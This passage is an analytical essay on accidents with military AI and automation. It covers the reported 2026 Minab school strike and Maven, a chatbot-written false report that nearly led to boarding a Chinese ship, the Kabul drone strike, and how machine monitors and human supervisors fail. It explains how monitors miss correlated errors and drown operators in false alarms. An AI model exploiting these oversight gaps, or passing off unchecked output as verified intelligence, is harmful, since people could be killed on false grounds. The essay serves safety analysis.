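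High-reliability theorists replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, among other cases. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, overlapping checks, a habit of reporting small faults, and letting the person nearest the problem make the decision. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many close calls that he largely sided with Perrow.

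If Perrow is right, training and extra checks have limits, and extra checks may even add complexity. A military should then reduce the damage a failure can do, by giving the weapon less ammunition or less freedom, or do without the system. If his opponents are right, the money is better spent on exercises and maintenance.

A single accident cannot settle whether Perrow's normal accident theory or high-reliability theory is right. Perrow's supporters can say that the accident was bound to happen eventually, and his opponents can say that the organisation was not reliable enough. A decade without accidents would not settle it either, because the system may not have run long enough to have one. A better test would compare units that use the same equipment equally often but differ in training and in how they report faults. High-reliability theory predicts that accidents in the best units will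 keep falling towards zero, while normal accident theory predicts that they will level off and that those remaining will come from combinations of faults nobody had reported or imagined. Another useful test would loosen the system's coupling, for example by adding a delay before firing, without changing the crew or their training. A sharp fall in accidents would then support Perrow's explanation.

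Scharre presents both Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, but the Tornado shootdown fits that description poorly. Exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF, and better training could have countered the crew's readiness to trust the computer, as he concedes. Gettysburg's crew had also seen its IFF fail repeatedly. In both cases people knew about the crucial weakness but did not fix it or pass it on, as high-reliability theorists would expect. This reading needs some caution because investigators who know the outcome can always pick out the warnings that mattered from the hundreds that did not. The F/A-18 shootdown over Karbala best supports Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Better training might have taught the operator what "ready" meant, but it could not have prepared him for a false missile that nobody had foreseen, or for an interceptor that hit an aircraft for reasons the Army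 could not explain afterwards.

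## False or outdated information that reaches the decision

In the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, equipment gave the crews wrong information, or none, in the minutes before they fired. But a team can also kill the wrong people when all its equipment works properly. The missile lands where its operators aimed it, but they are wrong about what is there, and they may be relying on information that somebody recorded years earlier.

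This kind of error starts with recorded information that was false from the beginning or became false when the place changed. Software or an analyst passes it on without its source or date, so "looked like a barracks in a 2012 photograph" becomes "barracks". Much later, an officer receives a recommendation to attack the barracks. He checks that the coordinates are right, that the weapon suits the building, that the attack serves the commander's aim and that the law allows an attack on a barracks. He can do all these checks correctly and still not discover that the building is now a clinic.

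A target list becomes less accurate as its entries age. If a share c of the listed sites change their use each year and nobody updates the entries, the share that is wrong after t years is 1 − (1 − c)^t. Suppose that one site in 200 changes each year (an invented figure). After seven years, about 3.4% of the entries are wrong, or 34 on a list of 1,000 targets. If somebody had confirmed every entry within the past year, at most about five would be wrong. Most of the 34 errors may be harmless, such as a depot that now stands empty, but some of the sites could now be schools, and nobody could identify them from the list alone.

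*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report, or even ask, where their data came from, and she thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. The article also cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that proposed people to bomb, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

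### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an Iranian governor, reported that a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in the southern town of Minab at around 10:45 that morning, about an hour into the bombing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds.

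Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to nearly 200. That September article gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gave nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 dead, and in May, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gave more than 170. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). ProPublica cited Iranian health officials for a toll above 165, with nearly 100 others wounded. The two estimates for children are close, so the totals differ mostly in the number of adults.

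The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The New York Times used geospatial data to work out when a fence first separated the two, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) repeats the newspaper's dates.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up between the school and the base | Forecast International |
| By 2017 | Builders finish walls and entrances that separate the school site from the base | Los Angeles Times |
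| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes changes at the site in a digital tool with no link to the official target database | Los Angeles Times |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several more times, and nobody updates the database | Los Angeles Times |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven, the military's targeting software, as a Revolutionary Guard facility and comes out as a recommended first-day target | Los Angeles Times |
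| 28 February 2026 | The missiles strike | Los Angeles Times |

The age of the intelligence may not fully explain the failure, though most reports describe it as outdated. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier, in about 2019. The walls and the pitch were already visible from space by then. If that report is right, the old images probably showed a school, and the failure was that nobody compared them with the label.

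The planners also had little time. President Trump's administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that assess the danger to civilians. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one. No member of any such team looked at the Minab site. Their review was customary but not required, and the officials did not know whether it would have prompted a warning.

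### Maven's part in the strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data streams and helps staff choose and rank targets and assign weapons. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

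Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further in Maven's defence. His sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, say that the base was a deliberate target, meaning that planners chose it in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had built over decades. People missed the changes in the images, and an internet search would have found the school. A former senior defence official similarly told The Washington Post that nobody should assume Maven nominated the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years (cited in Gupta, 2026, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*). Reports also differ about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude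 suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as a tool that scanned and summarised documents.

Most of this is consistent. People and an old database produced the false label. Maven then helped put the mislabeled site on a strike list so quickly that people had little time to question it, and some users apparently assumed the data were sound because they saw no warning. This is automation bias, which can occur even when the software works correctly. Albergotti's belief that AI would probably not have made the error is harder to accept. An AI system told to compare the label with current images might well have found the school, but the AI that Central Command had did not prevent the strike.

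Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. A preliminary review had already found the United States probably responsible. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Central Command then kept it under review. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off an intelligence review of the attack. In September, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released the report.

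A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* records the White House's reply that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The article also says that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Those fragments and the satellite images are the firmest evidence. Accounts of what happened inside the targeting system come only from unnamed officials, mainly through Bloomberg, whose articles the Los Angeles Times carried and others repeated.

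### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot falsely identified the ship's cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report and sent it across the military.

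That second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. An experienced reader may discount an answer that is recognizably from a chatbot. But once software had put the answer into the standard form, it looked "like any other" report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot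 was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The retellings disagree on some details. Israel National News attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one source, and The Indian Express to two. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo, while the others say the chatbot did. All these articles rely on one CNN report, so their agreement on the main points does not confirm it.

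Nobody has explained why the officials looked at the intelligence again. Perhaps every boarding requires a second reading, which would mean that a barrier worked, although late, or perhaps the two countries were lucky that one officer was curious. The pace of the operation also helped, because a commander can recall aircraft and boarding teams while they are on their way. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, so the next one may reach a unit that moves faster.

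### Kabul, August 2021

People can make the same kind of mistake without AI and with fresh information. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at Kabul airport, a US strike team followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. The team believed the driver was preparing another attack for Islamic State and fired when he pulled into a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike but admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake.

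Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what people already believe. The team had intelligence about a white Toyota, and everything the driver did that day seemed to fit. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

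A date stamp on the information might have saved the school in Minab. In Kabul, the team was watching live video, so a date stamp would not have helped Ahmadi, but someone arguing that he was an ordinary driver might have.

### Recording source and age

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, who has changed it and when somebody last confirmed it. A proper provenance record at the top of the report on the Chinese ship would have shown that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no person had checked the answer. The officials stopped the operation once they learned how the report had been produced, which is some evidence that such a record would work. Aircraft were already airborne by then, and the officials could have learned it from the record before take-off.

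The Minab case is less encouraging. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the database from which planners draw their targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two systems for remarks on imagery have historically lacked that link. Provenance therefore protects only if it stays attached to the fact until it reaches the screen on which the commander approves the strike. It also has to show when the site was last observed, because an entry may look new if a clerk corrected its spelling last month, even though nobody has observed the site for ten years.

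Software can copy the source and date of a new report automatically in a few seconds. Old records require far more work. The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual input, and the US Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that it could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for everyone to share standard data and stop relying on local databases, but it also states that no single system exists for doing so.

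### Forcing a new look at old entries

A stricter rule gives each entry an expiry date. After that date, the site comes off the strike list until somebody confirms it again.

The American military has had to update old target data in a hurry before. In the mid-2010s, some of its target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the records by hand. From 2017 it set out to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical ones took more than a year. That is too long in a crisis, but deliberate targets like the base in Minab are on lists for years before anyone attacks them, so most of the checking can be done in peacetime without delaying an operation.

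A second look may not correct the error. Several people looked at the Minab building again after 2019, but the entry stayed wrong, and published accounts do not explain why. A reviewer who only confirms that a building still stands at the right coordinates would miss that it is now a school. Reviewers need to check what the building is used for now, and they need the authority to correct the database.

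Palantir has since automated part of this job. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. This evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed source and includes no figures for how many bad entries the new function finds or misses, or how often it raises a false alarm. Other automated checks look promising for a case like Minab. Experts told the newspaper that a program could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

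Machines can run such comparisons in minutes, but people then have to spend their time on the alerts. The new function also creates a risk that users will check even less themselves. Before the strike, some users expected Maven to catch stale data even though Palantir accepted no responsibility for doing so, and they now have a better reason to expect it. Palantir could reduce this risk by showing users what the software did not examine as well as what it flagged.

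### Independent confirmation

Confirmation is independent only if it comes from a different original observation. Checks that rely on the same database entry will all be wrong if that entry is wrong. For the school, independent confirmation could have come from a current photograph, a phone listing or a person who knew the town.

American doctrine already has an optional procedure for catching such errors, called target vetting, in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and review new imagery and any disagreement over what the site is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it remains unclear whether anyone started the formal process. Albergotti describes a further check, in which reviewers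 look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd about a target, they can send it for a detailed computer comparison of old and new images. A reviewer who has only the outdated file has little reason to request the comparison, even though that is when the command needs it most. Running it on every target would mean it no longer depended on a reviewer noticing a problem.

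Assuming a proper check takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. The ten people who once made up Central Command's civilian-harm team could do it in 50 hours each. The one person left after the cuts would need more than 12 working weeks. Trained staff are scarce in any case. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He still sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

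Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, compares Israeli and Iranian systems using public sources and concludes that human control depends less on how sophisticated an algorithm is than on how many options it produces in a given time and how long people need to question each one. For example, if software proposes 60 targets an hour and a careful review takes 20 minutes, a command needs 20 reviewers to keep up. With five, it must slow the software down, leave three-quarters of the targets for later or approve them without careful review. Time pressure also makes people worse reviewers. In a University of Pennsylvania experiment that Gupta describes, a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI assistant. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*,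 witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### Red teams and the case for argument

A red team argues against the plan. In a strike cell, it might be one officer who has to make the best case that the man in the Toyota is an aid worker and say what the team would expect to see if he were. This is essentially what Said recommended after the Kabul strike.

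The psychologist William Lawless has built a general theory around the same idea, and his 2022 article *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* uses the Kabul strike as a case study. A risk determination is an organisation's official finding about a danger, and risk perceptions are people's views of it, including dissenting ones. Lawless argues that the Pentagon rushed its determination and suppressed other perceptions. He contrasts this with the US Department of Energy, which had mismanaged its military nuclear waste but, in his account, recovered once it had to defend its findings in public. He concludes that when the facts are uncertain, open debate is the best, and possibly the only, way to find the actual risk.

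*A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor, 2023) develops the theory with an analogy from quantum physics. It argues that a team's situation always supports two opposed interpretations, and that a measurement designed to converge on one makes the other harder to see. An intelligence report that gives a single conclusion is such a measurement. If that conclusion is "barracks", readers don't see the evidence that pointed to a school.

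The theory is more useful as a warning about debate within teams than as a guide to designing them. Lawless and colleagues say that nobody can tell who has won a debate without an impartial judge, jury, audience or measure. A strike cell rarely has one, because the commander who hears the argument usually wants the strike to succeed. Lawless and colleagues also warn that destructive conflict can use up the energy a team needs for its work, and that redundant members lower its performance. A challenger is therefore worth having only if he does something the others do not. A commander also cannot use the quantum mathematics to decide how long to let two officers argue or which of them to believe.

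Evidence that red teams prevent wrongful strikes is weaker than the evidence for the other safeguards. Said's recommendation came from studying one failure, and it is easy to write a convincing account in hindsight of how a challenger would have saved Ahmadi. Researchers could get better evidence from a trial in which they give strike teams recorded cases, some with real attackers and some with civilians, and assign a challenger to half of the teams. They would have to count the attackers the teams let through as well as the civilians they spared. In Kabul, the team feared another bomb at the airport, and a red team that always argued for waiting would eventually let a real bomber through.

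Anyone challenging a decision also needs independent information. In Minab, a red team with access only to the target database would have argued about the wrong building. With internet access, it might have found the school in ten minutes. The team in Kabul had time for such a check because it followed the car for eight hours, and a ship under way would still have been at sea after a ten-minute delay. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, so any challenge to its assumptions had to come earlier, when the army chose the computer's criteria and trained the crew.

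## How machines and people detect an error

A crew with one minute to decide can catch a wrong target only if a monitor or a person is already checking for mistakes. In the formula for expected catastrophes, d is the probability of detecting a dangerous error. Designers want d close to one, but most changes that help a monitor catch more errors also make it raise more false alarms, and people who hear too many of them stop responding.

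### What a machine monitor compares

A monitor needs something to compare the machine's output with, and the obvious choice is a second sensor. Suppose a drone carries a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which works out position from the drone's own movements. If each position reading has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 metres, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 7 metres. An alarm set to sound when they differ by 21 metres, or three standard deviations, will go off by chance in about 0.27% of comparisons, which is roughly ten false alarms an hour at one comparison a second. Raising the threshold to 28 metres reduces this to about one every four hours, but the readings can then differ by 27 metres without setting off the alarm. In a town, a discrepancy that large may put the drone over the wrong house.

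Comparing two sensors does not reveal an error when both are wrong in the same way. An enemy who transmits false satellite signals can gradually shift the drone's reported position. If the drone uses those signals to correct its inertial unit, the satellite and inertial positions drift together and the difference between them stays small. The two Patriot batteries both reported a missile that did not exist, so a program that compared their reports would also have found that they agreed.

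Another kind of monitor checks whether each new input is unlike the data used to train the system, or "out of distribution". The monitor might turn each image into a list of numbers describing its content, measure how far that list is from those of the training images, and give a warning if the distance exceeds a set limit. It could flag the dust storm in which the drone's labels become worthless. It would probably not flag a lorry carrying pipes in clear daylight, because the image is ordinary and only the label is wrong. It also does badly when a force moves to unfamiliar surroundings. A unit that goes from desert to snow will get a warning about nearly every image, and its operators may well switch the monitor off when they need it most.

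Many classifiers also report a confidence with each label. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right, so that 90% of the labels given at 90% confidence are correct. A classifier calibrated in a test can be relied on to stay calibrated only if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose the test used equal numbers of launchers and lorries. A launcher is then nine times as likely as a lorry to produce an image labelled "launcher" at 90% confidence. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher and the rest are lorries, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99 before it is labelled. The label raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, but the operator's screen still shows 90%.

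A language-model chatbot can write that it is almost certain, but it generates that phrase like the rest of the answer, and the phrase need not match how often such answers are right. Any doubt it expresses can also be lost when someone copies the answer into a report. The report on the Chinese ship reached commanders with no sign that a chatbot was involved.

A monitor can also check a sequence of actions. It might enforce a rule against firing unless two sensors have observed the target in the past two minutes, or give a warning when a drone has attacked three vehicles of the same type and no person has looked at the results. This catches errors that no single step reveals, such as a series of permitted turns that brings a drone closer and closer to a border. But a pattern takes several steps to appear, so the drone may attack three vehicles by mistake before the monitor gives a warning.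 The monitor also covers only the sequences its designers thought of. For example, engineers who never thought of testing the F-22 at the date line would not have written a rule about crossing it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 actions, and a monitor catches 99% of those errors but wrongly flags 1% of sound actions. Only about 1% of the monitor's alarms will be real, though an operator might expect 99%. A million actions include 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor catches 99, and 999,900 sound actions, of which it flags 9,999. That makes 99 real alarms out of 10,098.

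In general, let b be the share of actions that are dangerous errors (the base rate), s the share of those errors that the monitor catches, and f the share of sound actions that it flags:

share of alarms that are real = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

For half the alarms to be real, f must be about equal to b × s. Here that is about one false alarm per 10,000 sound actions, a hundredth of this monitor's rate. Raising s from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

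People tend to overlook base rates when they judge evidence, and trying harder does not seem to fix this. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues) tested this and three other biases on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Very large payments led the students to spend 40% longer on their answers, but the answers improved only slightly or not at all. Designers should therefore calculate how many alarms are likely to be real and tell operators in advance.

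A team that takes 1,000 actions a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm about every ten days. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times in 100, and each harmless dismissal would make the next one easier. Investigating every alarm for five minutes would take him 50 minutes a day. A swarm that took 50,000 actions a day would produce about 500 alarms and require more than 40 hours of checking each day.

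It is sometimes acceptable for most alarms to be false. If a check takes a minute and a missed error kills somebody, it is worth checking 100 false alarms to catch one real error. False alarms do much more harm when delay is itself dangerous, as it is for a battery under missile attack.

The following table compares some ways to reduce false alarms. The figures are invented and are for a million actions, 100 of which are dangerous errors.

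| Arrangement | Dangerous errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor checks every action | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| A stricter threshold catches 90% of errors and flags 0.1% of sound actions | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| An equally good, independent second test checks each alarm | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| The second test repeats a fifth of the first monitor's false alarms | 98 | 2,080 | 5% |
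| The first monitor checks only the 10,000 actions that could do irreversible harm | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The independent second test removes 99% of the false alarms and misses only one more error. Most of that gain disappears if the tests share a weakness, so a second algorithm analyzing the same image helps much less than a different sensor.

The last arrangement does as well as the independent test without any new equipment. It assumes that every dangerous error is among the 10,000 actions the designers marked as irreversible, such as releasing a weapon. The designers could easily leave out an action like a database entry, which would not seem irreversible when a clerk types it but may lead to a strike years later.

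Staged alarms combine these ideas. The system logs a weak sign of trouble. A stronger one triggers a check of the target by a second sensor, without alerting the operator. The operator hears an alarm only if this second test also indicates an error or if a weapon is about to leave the aircraft. With the independent test in the table, the operator would hear about 200 alarms per million actions instead of 10,000. At 1,000 actions a day, that is one alarm every five days, and about half would be real. The second test takes time, so the system has to start it early enough for the operator to respond.

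A monitor's silence is much more reliable than its alarms. Of the 989,902 actions that the first monitor in the table does not flag, only one is a dangerous error. But a broken monitor is also silent, as the failed IFF on USS Gettysburg was. A monitor should therefore test itself regularly and show the operator that it is working.

### People who only watch

A person supervising the 1,000-action team would see a dangerous error about once in ten days, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Psychologists have known since wartime studies of radar operators that people miss more signals the longer they watch, with much of the decline in the first half-hour. Watching a machine that usually works may be harder still. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30%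 of people sitting in a semi-autonomous car let it drive straight into an object on the road in front of them.

Even an alert supervisor can lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will come next. People build much of this awareness by doing the work. A supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds has to work out from the screen where the other aircraft are, which a pilot who had flown the route himself would already know. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), quotes the National Academies' conclusion that automation and AI leave people with poor situation awareness and make them perform worse when they have to intervene. The statement is advocacy that asks Congress to prohibit AI in defence unless it meets certain safeguards, but the conclusion it quotes draws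 on decades of research.

Supervisors miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions and its supervisor catches half of them, so 50 get through. A better machine makes one error in 10,000 actions, and its supervisor catches only 5% of errors because they are so rare. About one error now gets through, but the supervisor contributes almost nothing to the improvement. An analyst who still assumed that the supervisor caught half of all errors would expect about half as many uncaught errors as actually occur.

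Machines can also monitor people. Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a cockpit that tracked pilots' eyes, head position and workload and directed their attention during simulated dogfights. The pilots performed better, trusted the system more and had a lower workload. This is promising for vigilance, but such a system can also direct a pilot's attention to the wrong place.

### How often people follow wrong advice

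Automation bias can produce errors of omission, when the machine gives no alert, and errors of commission, when it gives a wrong recommendation. Nearly all the recent experiments test errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images in turn for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong.

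In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They reversed 58.3% of the identifications it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people did the task online. They reversed 67.3%, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people reversed 67.9% of the answers a humanlike robot disagreed with and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a machine that used a text box.

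It is sensible to change your answer if your adviser is more accurate than you are, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them whether any of their answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but 12 rounds gave them little chance to do so. A robot exactly as accurate as the people in the first experiment, with its own independent mistakes, would have disagreed with them in about 40% of rounds (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or about five out of 12. The random robot disagreed in six, so the participants had very little evidence against it. They trusted it without evidence that it was accurate, as a soldier might trust a new system on his first day with it.

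People also follow wrong advice on questions they could answer for themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people at the University of Pennsylvania's behavioural laboratory worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

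People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people who had worked alone. Yet a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score to about 51%. An army that judged an assistant by its users' average score could therefore adopt one that makes its staff less accurate when the assistant is wrong.

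The second experiment limited half of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Gupta's statement that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a faulty assistant comes from an analysis of all three experiments together, which compares people who adopted the wrong answer with people who rejected it and found the right one. Time pressure cut the share of people in the second group by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. It also raised the share who rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a wrong answer of their own, to 13.8%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88 for the odds ratio.

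Time pressure mainly stopped people who doubted the machine from working out the right answer. It did not make people much more likely to follow the machine. A crew in a hurry therefore needs a safe action it can take when in doubt, before it knows the right answer, such as holding fire or asking for data from another sensor.

### Who resists wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then identified ten more. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

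People who knew least about AI switched to agree with it in 20% of cases, compared with 25% of cases among those with a modest background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. An introductory course on AI could therefore make soldiers more likely to defer to it. But these figures count good and bad advice together, so they measure how much people rely on the AI, not how often it misleads them. Participants also had good reason to accept help, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance.

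Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Kahn's team estimates that in the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, wrong AI advice misled cadets in 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the AI had been tested. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training, while the civilians' rates barely differed.

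Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the civilians' 52%, although the estimates adjust for this. The civilians also answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes widely known. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part.

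The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably much too high, because only about half the advice was correct and the count appears to include everyone who did not switch answers, even people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

Some military choices have no right answer to check advice against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then had to decide how millions of deaths in an imaginary war would be split between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended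 protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No cadets reconsidered the problem without advice, so some of those who changed their choice might have done so anyway.

A human adviser thus influenced cadets about as much as a robot did. However, Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that people who took advice from an AI in ethically hard decisions felt less stress and less responsibility than those who took it from a human, although they thought the AI performed worse. People who feel less responsible for a decision have less reason to look for errors in it.

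### Remedies

Designers often propose that the machine explain its output. In the lorry case, the drone might report long tubes on a flat-bed truck. That explanation is true but fits a load of pipes equally well, so it doesn't help the operator spot the error and may make him more confident in the label. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily without reasons as with them. They suggest that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma, in which case the quality of the reasons hardly matters.

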